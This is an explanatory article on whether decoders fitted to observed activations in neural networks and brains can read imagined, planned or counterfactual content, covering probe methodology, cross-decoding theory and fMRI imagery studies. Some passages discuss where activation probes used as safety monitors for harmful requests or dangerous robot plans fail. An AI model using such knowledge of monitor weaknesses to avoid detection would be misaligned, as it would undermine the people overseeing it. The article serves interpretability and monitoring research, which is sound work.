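# Can decoders trained on observed states read what an AI system imagines, plans or supposes?

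## What a decoder reads, and what it means for content to be imagined, planned or counterfactual

A decoder, also called a probe, is a small statistical model that predicts a property of the world from the internal activity of a larger system, such as a brain or an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists use decoders to work out from a brain scan which picture a person is looking at. AI researchers use them to find out what the numbers inside a network represent, such as whether a statement is true or where an object lies on a table. Alain and Bengio introduced the version most common in AI in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), to study what each layer of an image-recognition network contributes.

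Researchers nearly always fit a decoder on activity whose cause they know, because they need the right answers to fit it. But many of the states they most want to read have no such cause. A robot's plan, a forecast of the next few seconds and a scene that a language model imagines on request all represent something that is not in the input. A decoder will return a number for these states too, but it is not obvious how accurately that number describes what they represent.

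### How researchers fit and test a decoder

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer. OpenVLA, an open-source model that converts a camera image and a written command into robot movements, produces 33 such lists, each 4,096 numbers long.

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), Lu, Li and colleagues fitted decoders to all 33 sets of OpenVLA's activations. In their simulated tasks, a robot arm picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. They recorded the activations at every time step, while small detector programs labelled which statements were true of the scene at that moment, such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the bowl is in the gripper". A linear decoder multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in a set by a weight, adds up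 the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. This doesn't change OpenVLA, because the decoder only uses a copy of its activations. The same method works for quantities. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the labels are the positions of a robot's gripper and an object, taken directly from the simulator, and the best decoder locates the gripper to within about a centimetre.

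Decoders are kept simple because a flexible enough decoder can compute a property from raw signals even if the system being studied has not computed it. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", according to *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021). A decoder may be able to identify objects from the eye's signals, but this does not show that the eye recognises objects.

A decoder must be tested on data it was not trained on. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so Lu and colleagues put each whole episode in either the training set or the test set. They also excluded statements that were true in under 1% or over 99% of frames, because a decoder could score well on those by always giving the same answer. Accuracy was above 90% at most layers, but they caution that the task was easy, since most objects stood in the same place throughout and the robot always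 carried one of two bowls to the same plate.

Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the decoder scores a randomly chosen positive case (bowl in gripper) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the decoder tends to score negative cases higher.

### Why the labels run out

In the robot studies, the simulator supplied the labels, which were correct for the network's activity because the scene had caused that activity. Such activity is an observation-driven state, meaning that it was caused by an input containing the thing it represents. Activity that represents something absent from the input is an internally generated state.

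An experiment in Zahorodnii (2025), *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, contains both. Zahorodnii trained a network to predict what comes next in Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The network receives only the distance to the nearest obstacle in 180 directions. The game program separately supplies the bird's true height, speed and angle, which give the decoder an exact label at every moment. Partway through a flight, Zahorodnii cut the network off from the game and fed it its own predictions instead. The game still supplies the bird's true height at each later moment, but the flight the network predicts drifts away from the real one. If a decoder then returns a height that differs from the game's, either it has misread the network or it has correctly read a wrong prediction, and comparing the two heights can't show which.

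Most internally generated states lack even that. Researchers then score the decoder against a proxy target, a stand-in such as the instruction that prompted the imagining or a picture shown earlier. The score is valid only to the extent that the system represented what it was supposed to.

### Training in one condition, testing in another

Brain researchers faced the problem of using a decoder trained in one setting in another early on, and *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) describes the procedure. For example, people might either see or touch an apple and a banana. In within-condition decoding, the researcher trains the decoder on some of the seeing trials and tests it on the others. In cross-decoding, the researcher trains it on seeing trials and tests it on touching trials.

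A decoder can work within each of two conditions even if one trained on the first condition fails on the second. A brain region might, for example, hold two intermingled groups of neurons, one for sight and one for touch, whose patterns are both readable but have nothing in common. Kaplan and colleagues cite a study of the game rock, paper, scissors that looks like such a case. In one region of the parietal cortex, one decoder could distinguish the three hand shapes when people made them, and another could when people watched them, but a decoder trained on one condition failed on the other. Within-condition decoding is therefore the baseline for judging cross-decoding. If a decoder trained on seen objects fails on imagined ones, the researcher needs to know whether a decoder trained on imagined objects would have done better.

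The direction of training can matter too. In another study that Kaplan and colleagues review, a decoder trained on imagined hand actions worked on performed ones, but one trained on performed actions failed on imagined ones. They recommend reporting both directions, so that nobody picks the better result afterwards. With AI systems, researchers often have to train on observed states, because only those have trustworthy labels.

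Researchers have used the same procedure on language models. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a probe trained on isolated words and then tested on different words inside sentences. In one model, its AUROC was 0.94 on isolated words and 0.91 in context. The drop was small, but the words were present in the input both times. Moving from seen to imagined content is a larger change, and whether a decoder still works depends on how closely the activity patterns for the two correspond.

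### Five ways for content to be absent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) defines imagining as representing "without aiming at things as they actually, presently, and subjectively are". That covers a great deal, and for the purpose of reading a machine it is worth splitting up. Take a robot arm at a table with a cup on it, and a decoder fitted in Lu and colleagues' manner to read "the cup is in the gripper". (To say that the robot imagines or supposes something is a statement about what its activity stands for. It does not imply that the robot has experiences.)

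Prediction is the simplest case. For example, as a gripper closes on a cup, the network's activity might represent the scene half a second later, with the cup held. The actual scene can soon be observed and used as a rough check.

A plan concerns what the robot aims to do, such as lift a cup and then set it on the shelf. Plans can differ from predictions, since a robot may plan to lift a cup while predicting that the cup will slip. The robot's behaviour gives some evidence of its plan if it carries the plan out, but not if it drops the plan halfway.

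Now suppose that the cup stays where it is and an operator types "imagine the cup in your gripper". The robot need not move or expect anything as a result, and the instruction is the only record of what it was to imagine. Philosophers have noticed that the same mental image can serve for imagining a suitcase and for imagining a suitcase with a cat hidden behind it. Many of them conclude that the image alone does not determine what a person imagines, and that something like a label or an intention has to complete it. If machines are similar in this respect, a decoder that reads only the image-like part will miss whatever the rest adds, such as the hidden cat.

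Supposing something for the sake of argument is different again, because the purpose is to reason through its consequences. For example, a system might suppose that a cup is full of hot tea to work out how fast the arm may move. People disagree about whether this is a kind of imagining, and one side holds that supposition lacks imagination's sensory detail. This matters because a decoder fitted on activity from a camera may recover little from a supposition that has no picture-like part.

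Finally, there are counterfactuals in the strict sense. For example, the robot took the cup by the rim, and the cup slipped and broke. Would it have broken if the robot had taken it by the handle? This question is about the same cup on the same occasion. Only the grip changes, while everything else stays the same, including the film of water on the glaze and the tremor in the motor.

AI researchers often use "counterfactual" more loosely, for any prediction about an action that the system did not take. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains why such a prediction is not enough. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, and it learns from records of what came before, what the driver did and what came after. Given a different action, it predicts what tends to follow such a history. A strict counterfactual must also use the actual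 outcome as evidence about hidden circumstances. The broken cup suggests that the rim was wet, and a wet rim might mean a wet handle. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) divides the task into three steps: inferring the hidden circumstances from the actual outcome, changing the one decision, and running the model forward under the same circumstances. Unless the inference is sound, the result is "only conditional generation with causal language attached". *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) reports a proof that records of actual events are not enough to answer a counterfactual question.

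Content can change from one of these kinds to another over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a bet on a coin toss, where one says "if the coin lands heads, you will win" before the toss and "if the coin had landed heads, you would have won" after it lands tails. Similarly, "the cup is on the shelf" may be the content of a plan at first and of a counterfactual after the cup breaks. A decoder for "on the shelf" might return the same score both times.

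### What "valid" can mean

Suppose the decoder for "the cup is in the gripper" returns a high score while the gripper is empty. Whether this is a valid reading of something the robot plans or imagines involves several separate questions, and a decoder can pass on some and fail on the rest. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) provides a precedent for separating them. It sets separate criteria for saying that a language model has a representation of belief, including accuracy, coherence and use, and argues that accuracy alone is insufficient.

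The weakest claim is that the decoder beats chance, meaning that its score is higher when the robot imagines the cup in its gripper than when it imagines an empty gripper, more often than luck would produce. Even this claim needs a proper baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, recommends control tasks, in which the researcher gives the inputs random labels and fits the decoder again. Accuracy on random labels reflects the decoder's own capacity to fit patterns, so only accuracy above that level is evidence about the network.

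A decoder can beat chance on imagined states and still be useless as an alarm, because a threshold set on observed states may not suit imagined ones. Suppose an observed held cup scores about 0.9 and an observed empty gripper about 0.2, so an engineer sets the alarm at 0.5. If an imagined held cup scores 0.4 and an imagined empty gripper 0.1, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but the alarm never sounds. The order can also flip, so that the imagined cup scores lower than its absence. For this reason, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which tests decoders fitted on textbook language against other styles of writing, lists AUROC, calibration and threshold measures separately.

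A decoder may also read the cue that prompted the content rather than the content itself. An instruction to imagine a cup contains the word "cup", which affects the activations whether or not the system imagines anything. Decoders that companies might use to catch harmful requests have a similar problem. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that such decoders flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly reading the appearance of harm. Decoders for truth have the same weakness. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts earlier findings that some of them fail even on negated sentences.

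A decoder may read content correctly without showing whether the system treats it as actual. In Alan Leslie's experiments, children at a pretend tea party see one of several empty cups tipped over, then treat that cup as empty and the others as full. They draw the same inferences as they would about real tea, but they do not expect a wet table. On one influential view, beliefs and imaginings share a format and differ in how the mind uses them. If that is true of a robot, a decoder could give "the cup is in the gripper" the same score whether the robot is holding the cup, plans to hold it or only supposes that it is holding it. Someone who wants to stop the robot before it acts on a dangerous plan needs to distinguish these cases.

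The last sense of validity is that the system uses what the decoder reads. Decodability alone does not establish this. As Barez and colleagues put it, a network can carry leftover information that no later step ever consults. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, show how wide the gap can be. They kept a robot's scene fixed and changed the instruction so that it named a different object within reach. Decoders recovered the newly named object almost perfectly from the two robot models they probed. In simulation, those models nevertheless went for the old object in 86.5% and 96.5% of trials, and for the requested one in 13% and 1.3%. (The decoders worked on activity belonging to the words of the instruction, so they may have been reading little more than the object's name.)

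To show that a system uses the information a decoder reads, researchers have to intervene on the system's activations. In amnesic probing, they remove the direction that the decoder reads and see whether the system's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of a truth decoder on a language model, with the activations split into thousands of smaller components. Removing 16 components that mattered both to the decoder and to the model's true-or-false answer flipped that answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the decoder flipped it on 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped it on 1%. A change in behaviour is good evidence that the system uses the information, provided the removal hasn't damaged anything else. If behaviour doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that the system doesn't use the information,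 because the network may also hold it somewhere else.

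## What must hold for a decoder to carry over

A decoder fitted on observed states usually does worse on imagined ones, and the remedy depends on the cause. If imagining produces a weaker version of the same activity pattern, a researcher can keep the decoder and average over more trials. If it produces a different pattern, averaging won't help much, and the researcher has to refit the decoder.

### Gain and code

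Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, put both possibilities into one equation:

x = A f(s) + noise

Here s is the content, such as a cup in the gripper, and x is the activity that the researcher records. The code f turns the content into a pattern of activity. The gain A sets how strongly that pattern appears, and the noise is everything else that varies from one trial to the next. Under the shared-code hypothesis, f is the same for observed and imagined content, and only the gain and the noise differ. Under the altered-code hypothesis, f itself differs. (The distinction only makes sense if A is limited to making signals stronger or weaker. If A could also mix signals together, it could absorb any linear change in the code.)

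Suppose a decoder classifies states as "cup held" or "cup not held", which are equally common. It outputs "held" if its reading, the weighted sum of the activations, is above zero. For observed states, the readings average +2 when the gripper holds the cup and −2 when it doesn't. The noise is bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The decoder is wrong only when the noise pushes a reading at least two standard deviations the wrong way, so it is right 97.7% of the time.

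Suppose that imagining halves the gain. The averages shrink to +1 and −1, so it takes only one standard deviation of noise to cause a mistake, and accuracy falls to 84.1%. Doubling the noise at full gain would have the same effect on accuracy.

Suppose instead that the gain stays the same but the code rotates by 60 degrees. If the activity is drawn as points on a sheet of paper, the observed states lie on either side of the centre along one line, and the imagined states lie equally far out along a second line, at 60 degrees to the first. The decoder measures only position along the first line. A point 2 units out along the second line is 2 × cos 60°, or 1 unit, out along the first. The readings therefore again average +1 and −1, and accuracy is still 84.1%.

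### The retention ratio, and what it hides

To compare such drops between methods, Zhang and colleagues use a retention ratio, the fraction of a decoder's above-chance performance that survives the move to imagined content:

retention ratio = (score on imagined states − chance) / (score on observed states − chance)

With chance at 50%, the ratio is 34.1 / 47.7, or about 0.71, in both cases above, so it doesn't distinguish a weaker signal from a rotated code.

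Training a new decoder on the imagined states can distinguish a halved gain from a rotated code. If the gain has halved, the new decoder gets 84.1%, the same as the old one, because the two groups of states now overlap too much for any choice of weights to do better. If the code has rotated, the new decoder gets 97.7%, because the imagined states are as easy to separate as the observed ones. The old decoder did worse because it was measuring along the wrong line.

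The ratio also depends on how well the decoder separates observed states. If the observed averages were +1 and −1, halving the gain would give a ratio of 0.56 instead of 0.71. If they were +4 and −4, the ratio would be 0.95, because the averages would still be far apart after halving. The ratio also depends on which score is used. In the original example, halving the gain lowers AUROC from 0.998 to 0.92, which gives a ratio of 0.85 for the same data. And when a decoder barely works on observed states, the ratio means very little, as Zhang and colleagues warn. If accuracy is 52% on observed states and 51% on imagined ones, the ratio is 0.5, but an error of one percentage point in the first figure could make it 1.

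*Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* describes a related measure for people who view the same object categories during two different tasks. It takes how far accuracy exceeds chance when a decoder is trained on one task and tested on the other, averaged over both directions, and divides this by how far accuracy exceeds chance within tasks. In the cup example, this version does separate the two cases, since it is 1 when only the gain changes and about 0.71 when the code rotates by 60 degrees. But it needs a decoder trained on each condition, so it can't be used when only observed states have labels.

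### Why a different best decoder doesn't prove a different code

The best decoder changes between observed and imagined states even when they share a code, so a researcher can't test for a shared code by fitting a decoder to each and checking whether the two differ. Suppose a state gives a reading of +1. If the state is observed, the probability that the cup is held is 98%. If it is imagined at half gain, the probability is 88%, because a reading of +1 is now less unusual for an empty gripper. If the decoder has to estimate a value, with +2 for held and −2 for empty, its best estimate falls from 1.93 to 1.52.

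Statisticians call this shrinkage, where the best estimate moves closer to the average as the evidence gets noisier. In this example the best threshold stays at zero, so shrinkage affects the decoder's confidence but not its yes-or-no answers. The fitted weights still differ, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this difference alone does not show that the code has changed.

Uneven gain is harder to deal with. Suppose two signals contribute equally to the observed pattern, and one of them disappears when the content is imagined, leaving only its noise. The old decoder again gets 84.1%, but a new one gets 92.1% because it can learn to ignore that noise. This advantage looks like evidence for an altered code, although only the strength of one signal has changed.

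Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a more careful comparison. A researcher would fit a decoder on observed states and then make two versions for imagined states. The first can change only the strength of each signal or brain region, while the second can change all the weights. If the first predicts new imagined trials as well as the second, that supports a shared code. If the second predicts them better by more than its extra freedom would explain, that supports an altered code.

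Even this comparison relies on labels that record what the system was asked to imagine. Suppose the code and the gain are unchanged, but the system imagines the opposite of what it was told on one trial in seven. The old decoder then scores 84.1% against the instructions, and so does a new decoder trained on many such trials. A weaker signal could produce the same two scores, but the readings would help distinguish the two cases. Here they would still cluster around +2 and −2, whereas a weaker signal would bring them closer together.

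A decoder's failure to carry over doesn't rule out a shared code either. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a brain region may contain some voxels (the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain) that distinguish objects by sight, others that distinguish them by touch, and a third group that distinguishes them less clearly but in the same way for both. A decoder trained on sight may give most of its weight to the sight voxels and almost none to the shared ones, so it fails on touch even though a decoder that relied on the shared voxels would have worked. The researchers suggest choosing voxels that respond in both conditions, instead of those that best separate the objects in one.

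### Offsets and larger rotations

Imagining might also shift every reading by the same amount. Suppose it halves the gain and adds 2 to each reading, so that readings now average +3 for held cups and +1 for empty grippers. The decoder still uses zero as the dividing line, so it labels nearly all the held cups correctly but also labels 84% of the empty grippers "held". Its accuracy drops to about 58%, while its AUROC stays at 0.92 because the offset doesn't change the ranking of the readings.

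*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge (2026)* reports a case like this, with probes that look for moral content in a language model's activations. With weights fitted on plain statements, the probes ranked a moral text above a neutral one in over 95% of pairs taken from stories about dilemmas. But the threshold fitted on the same statements failed on the stories because the probes' readings had shifted.

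An offset is fairly easy to correct if the two kinds of state are equally common. The researcher can move the threshold to the average of the unlabelled readings, which restores accuracy to 84.1% in the cup example. If they aren't equally common, the average is no longer the midpoint between the two groups. With 80% held cups, the threshold would move to 2.6, overshooting the midpoint of 2.

The effect of a rotation depends on its size. A rotation of 30 degrees lowers the decoder's accuracy by less than two percentage points. At 90 degrees, the imagined states differ only in a direction the decoder ignores, so its accuracy falls to chance. At 180 degrees, the imagined pattern for a held cup matches the observed pattern for an empty gripper, so the decoder is wrong 97.7% of the time.

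| How imagined states differ from observed ones | Accuracy of old decoder | AUROC of old decoder | Retention ratio (accuracy) | Accuracy of decoder trained on imagined states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 97.7% | 0.998 | 1 | 97.7% |
| Half the gain | 84.1% | 0.92 | 0.71 | 84.1% |
| Half the gain, offset of 2 | 57.9% | 0.92 | 0.17 | 84.1% |
| Code rotated 30° | 95.8% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 97.7% |
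| Code rotated 60° | 84.1% | 0.92 | 0.71 | 97.7% |
| Code rotated 90° | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 97.7% |
| Code rotated 180° | 2.3% | 0.002 | −1 | 97.7% |

Tsatsos measured rotations in real language models. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to successors, which developers had made by training the base models further. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Even so, the probes' AUROC never fell by more than 0.015, and it sometimes rose. For the successors trained on a stronger model's reasoning, the cosine rule from the cup example predicts that a probe should keep 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. The probes kept 88% to 98%. The rule is exact only if noise is equal in every direction, which real activations rarely satisfy, so an angle gives only a rough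 idea of how well a decoder will carry over. (In these tests the model changed, but the prompts were in the input throughout.)

A rotation of 30 degrees is also small for a space of 4,096 activations, where two directions picked at random are almost always within three degrees of perpendicular. If the code for imagined content were unrelated to the code for observed content, we would therefore expect a decoder to perform near chance. If the decoder's answers were clearly reversed, that would suggest the two codes are systematically related.

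### What can be guaranteed without labels

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name of domain adaptation. For example, a company might train a spam filter on one group of users' emails and then use it for someone else. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error in the new setting. In the terms used here, it is:

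error on imagined states ≤ error on observed states + ½ d + sampling term + λ

The limit applies to every decoder in a chosen family, such as all linear decoders. The error on observed states, 2.3% in the cup example, is the easiest part to measure.

The divergence, d, measures how different the observed and imagined states look without their labels. It is twice the largest gap that any two decoders from the family can produce between how often they disagree on observed states and how often they disagree on imagined ones. In the half-gain example, decoders with thresholds at −1.5 and +1.5 disagree on 31% of observed states and 69% of imagined ones, a gap of 38 percentage points, which is about the largest possible.

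The sampling term accounts for the error in estimating d from a limited number of states. It shrinks with more data and grows with more flexible decoders. For linear decoders on 4,096 activations, with 10,000 states of each kind, it is more than 11. An error rate can't be above 1, so the formula guarantees nothing in this case.

Finally, λ is the lowest sum of errors on observed and imagined states that any single decoder can achieve. A low λ means that one decoder can read both kinds of state accurately. In the half-gain example, the original decoder already achieves the lowest sum, so λ is about 18%.

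With unlimited data, the sampling term vanishes and the other three add up to about 58%. The actual error on the imagined states is 15.9%. The limit is correct but too loose to predict the error. It is more useful for identifying what a researcher can check without labels.

With a 90-degree rotation, the imagined states lie along a different line from the observed ones, so a researcher could detect the change without labels. A single decoder pointing halfway between the two lines would also work fairly well on both, with a λ of about 16%. With a 180-degree rotation, the imagined states lie exactly where the observed ones do, but with the labels swapped. The divergence is zero and the error on observed states is still 2.3%, but λ is 100% because any answer that is right in one condition is wrong in the other. *A survey on domain adaptation theory (2020)* notes that estimating this kind of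 mismatch usually takes at least some labelled data from the new setting, and for imagined content the available labels are proxies.

Making the two sets of states look alike does not ensure that a decoder carries over, and can make it do worse. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. In the first condition, states are numbers between −1 and 0, and those in the upper half are positive. In the second, they are numbers between 1 and 2, and those in the lower half are positive. A decoder that answers "positive" for everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right. If both sets are shifted onto the range from 0 to 1, they match perfectly, but the upper half is now positive in the first condition and negative in the second, so the better a decoder does on the first, the worse it does on the second. Zhang and colleagues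 raise a related concern about methods that align brain activity during imagination with activity during observation before decoding it. Such methods assume that the two have a common structure, which is false if the altered-code hypothesis is right.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can, in general, avoid the need for labels from the second condition. They assume that any given state would have the same correct label in both conditions, which sounds like a strong assumption. Even then, a small divergence between the conditions doesn't guarantee success, and neither does the existence of a decoder that works in both. In one of their examples, the states of the two conditions alternate along a line, with all those from the first labelled negative and all those from the second labelled positive. No state has conflicting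 labels, and the two sets look almost the same without labels, but a decoder trained on the first gets nearly everything in the second wrong.

A popular remedy gives more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new data. This can greatly improve results on one task and ruin them on another, even when the researcher can't tell the two tasks apart using the available data. So unless the researcher has trustworthy labels for at least a few imagined states, applying a decoder to those states relies on some assumption about the code.

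### When a decoder carries over in only one direction

The result can depend on which state the decoder is trained on and which it is tested on, as it did for imagined and performed hand actions. Such an asymmetry may not reflect how the states are encoded, though it is commonly interpreted to mean that imagining uses only some of the neurons that seeing uses.

van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, showed with simulations that there may be a duller explanation. They created an artificial brain region of 900 voxels, 392 of which responded differently to two stimuli. They then generated two datasets from exactly the same underlying pattern and varied only the amount of noise. When both datasets were equally noisy, the direction of training made no difference. When one was much noisier, decoders did better if they were trained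 on the noisy data and tested on the clean data. With a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.05 in one dataset and over 0.4 in the other, the gap was more than ten percentage points.

The cup example helps explain why. A decoder with the ideal weights gets only 84.1% on imagined states at half gain, because those states overlap. If noise leaves a decoder trained on these imagined states 45 degrees off the ideal direction, it still gets 92.1% on observed states, because they are far enough apart to tolerate the error. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck add that clean training data can make the exact boundary depend on a few trials. This does little harm when the test data are equally clean, but it matters when they are noisy.

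An asymmetry can also arise when one condition involves only some of the voxels involved in the other. In another simulation, the informative voxels in one dataset were a small subset of those in the other. Decoders trained on the dataset with fewer informative voxels carried over better than decoders trained on the other, and when the subset was small enough, this happened even with equal noise. An asymmetry is therefore evidence for a subset only if the researcher has shown that the two conditions are about equally noisy, and seeing and imagining probably are not.

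Some published interpretations seem weaker given the simulations. *Is the Sensorimotor Cortex Relevant for Speech Perception and Understanding?*, a review, cites a study in which decoders trained on imagery and tested on perception did worse than decoders trained on perception and tested on imagery. The suggested reason is that imagery patterns are a subset of perception patterns. But in the simulations, making imagery patterns a subset produces the opposite asymmetry, and so does making imagery noisier. Something else must have caused the study's result, such as a difference in how the researchers selected voxels or trials.

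*Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* does better by deriving the asymmetry from a theory in advance. According to the theory, stimuli that people notice go through all the processing stages that unnoticed stimuli do, plus others. A decoder trained on unnoticed stimuli should therefore carry over better than one trained on noticed stimuli. But brain activity was also more reliable for noticed stimuli, and this difference in noise would favour the same direction.

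Testing only whether two conditions share a pattern doesn't require choosing which one to train on and which to test on. In *A Test for Shared Patterns in Cross-modal Brain Activation Analysis*, Kalinina, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) average the activity for each category in each condition, for example seen people, seen cars, imagined people and imagined cars. They then check whether the average for seen people is more like the one for imagined people than the one for imagined cars, and likewise for seen cars. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they shuffle the pairing of the two conditions thousands of times. On artificial data, the test detected shared patterns more often than cross-decoding did, with a similar rate of false alarms. However, it can't distinguish a weaker signal from a moderately rotated code, since both leave some resemblance.

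van den Hurk and Op de Beeck agree with Kaplan and colleagues that researchers should report both directions, but they would use the better one to judge whether the patterns are similar. That is reasonable for a neuroscientist who wants to know whether seeing and imagining have anything in common. But if imagined states are noisier, the better direction is usually from imagined to observed, and someone who has labels only for observed states has to use the other one.

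## Reading imagined pictures from brain activity with decoders trained on seen ones

Since about 2009, neuroscientists have trained decoders on the brain activity of people looking at pictures and then applied them while the same people imagine pictures. Most of these experiments use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain (voxels) as an indirect sign of neural activity. The participants can say what they imagined, and the researchers can train a second decoder on the imagining trials alone. They can therefore compare the first decoder with a within-condition baseline, which researchers often lack for AI systems.

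### Letters, categories and places

In an early test published in 2009, Mark Stokes and colleagues had people see letters on some trials and imagine them on others. According to Kaplan and colleagues, Stokes's team trained a decoder on the seeing trials and tested it on the imagining ones. They used activity from the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to the shapes of objects. The decoder could identify which letter a person was imagining. However, a decoder trained on imagining did better, according to *Imagery and Perception Share Cortical Representations of Content and Location* (Cichy, Heinzle and Haynes, 2012).

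In *Reading the mind's eye*, Reddy, Tsuchiya and Serre (2010) trained decoders to identify which of four categories (food, tools, faces or buildings) a person was seeing or imagining. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In object-responsive cortex, decoders trained and tested on seeing were right 67% of the time, and those trained and tested on imagining were right 50% of the time. Decoders trained on one and tested on the other were right 47% of the time in one direction and 52% in the other.

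Cross-decoding kept only 52% to 64% of the above-chance performance when measured against the 67%, but 88% to 108% when measured against the 50%. So decoders that crossed between seeing and imagining did about as well as decoders trained and tested on imagining. In the cup example, the old and new decoders also tie when the gain falls, but the new decoder does better when the code rotates. The Reddy figures therefore suggest that decoders lose accuracy on imagined pictures mostly because the activity patterns are harder to tell apart, not because the weights are wrong.

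But a tie doesn't rule out a moderate change of code, because a decoder trained on imagining has to learn its weights from noisy data. Suppose imagining halves the gain in the cup example, so that ideal weights would give 84.1%. If noise leaves the decoder trained on imagining 45 degrees off the ideal direction, it gets only 76%. If the code has also rotated by 45 degrees, a decoder trained on clean observed states gets 76% too, so the two tie even though the code has changed. More imagining trials would help, because they would improve only the decoder trained on imagining.

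Reddy and colleagues' results held when they left out the areas that specialise in particular categories, so the decoders were not relying only on, say, a region for faces. The weights of the two kinds of decoder were also more alike in the temporal lobe than in the parts of the brain that map the visual field, which is some evidence for a shared code.

Cichy and colleagues tested what people imagine separately from where they imagine it. Sixteen people saw objects, scenes, body parts and faces to the left or right of a screen's centre. On other trials, a spoken cue told them which picture to imagine and on which side. The researchers trained decoders on brain activity during imagining and tested them on activity during seeing, with two categories at a time, so chance was 50%. They studied six kinds of region that each respond most strongly to one category, such as the fusiform face area.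 In five of the six, decoders beat chance on pairs that included the region's preferred category. In four, they also beat chance on pairs that left it out, such as scenes and body parts in the face area.

The cue was a sound and the test trials were pictures, so these decoders can't have succeeded by reading the sound. They could still have read the general idea of a face instead of an image of one.

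For location, the researchers trained a decoder to tell left from right with one imagined category and tested it with a different seen category. This worked in early visual cortex and in high-level regions on the side of the brain, but they found no evidence that it worked in high-level regions on the underside. Category decoding carried over better on the underside than on the side, so decoding in the same region can carry over for one property but not for another. The location result may have a simpler explanation, which is that people paid attention to the side where they had just been told to imagine something.

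When Cichy and colleagues trained decoders on seeing and tested them on imagining, the results were similar but weaker, and some were no longer statistically significant. Decoders both trained and tested on imagining were also weak and unreliable. Cichy and colleagues suggest that an imagined picture has only some of the features of a seen one. However, van den Hurk and Op de Beeck's simulations suggest that noise alone could produce both results.

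Transfer also extends from broad categories to individual scenes. In *Decoding individual natural scene representations during perception and imagery*, Johnson and Johnson (2014) had people memorise particular natural scenes, such as landscapes. In several brain areas that respond to scenes, the pattern that distinguished one seen scene from another returned when people visualised it. However, a voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so a shared voxel pattern need not mean that the same neurons are involved. This is one reason *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* stresses the need for single-neuron recordings too.

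### Early visual cortex

Transfer from seen to imagined pictures is much less dependable in early visual cortex (areas V1, V2 and V3, at the back of the brain) than in later areas. Early visual cortex registers details such as edges at particular places in the visual field, while later areas respond to shapes and kinds of object. Reddy and colleagues could read the category of seen pictures in areas that map the visual field, but cross-decoding between seen and imagined pictures there was no better than chance. Decoders trained on imagining failed there too, so the result doesn't show that seeing and imagining used different codes. There may have been too little signal to read.

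Cichy and colleagues also found no transfer of category from seen to imagined pictures in early visual cortex, although seen categories were readable there. They suggest that a small visual task participants had to do at the centre of the screen between trials might have interfered, or that participants may not have imagined the pictures in enough detail to involve these areas.

Other experiments have found transfer in V1. Ragni and colleagues, discussing the disagreement, cite a 2013 study by Albers and colleagues that decoded the orientation of striped patterns across seeing and imagining. The results may differ partly because the experiments used different kinds of images. V1 responds directly to orientation, whereas two pictures of faces may have few edges in the same places.

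Thomas Naselaris and colleagues (2015) found picture-specific information in early visual cortex with an encoding model. Unlike a decoder, an encoding model predicts the activity of each voxel from the features of a picture, such as the strength of edges at each position and orientation. They fitted the model to activity from seen pictures and then had people recall one of five artworks they had memorised. To identify the artwork, they predicted the activity for each candidate picture and chose the candidate whose prediction correlated best with the measured activity. Zhang and colleagues report that this method picked out the recalled artwork from among random photographs well above chance. It worked with thousands of candidates, even from voxels in V1 or V2.

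This success is compatible with the failures of category decoders. A category decoder relies on something that all faces have in common, which early visual cortex may not supply, whereas the encoding model only has to match one particular picture. Correlation is also unaffected by a uniform change in gain or offset, although noise still matters more when the signal is weaker.

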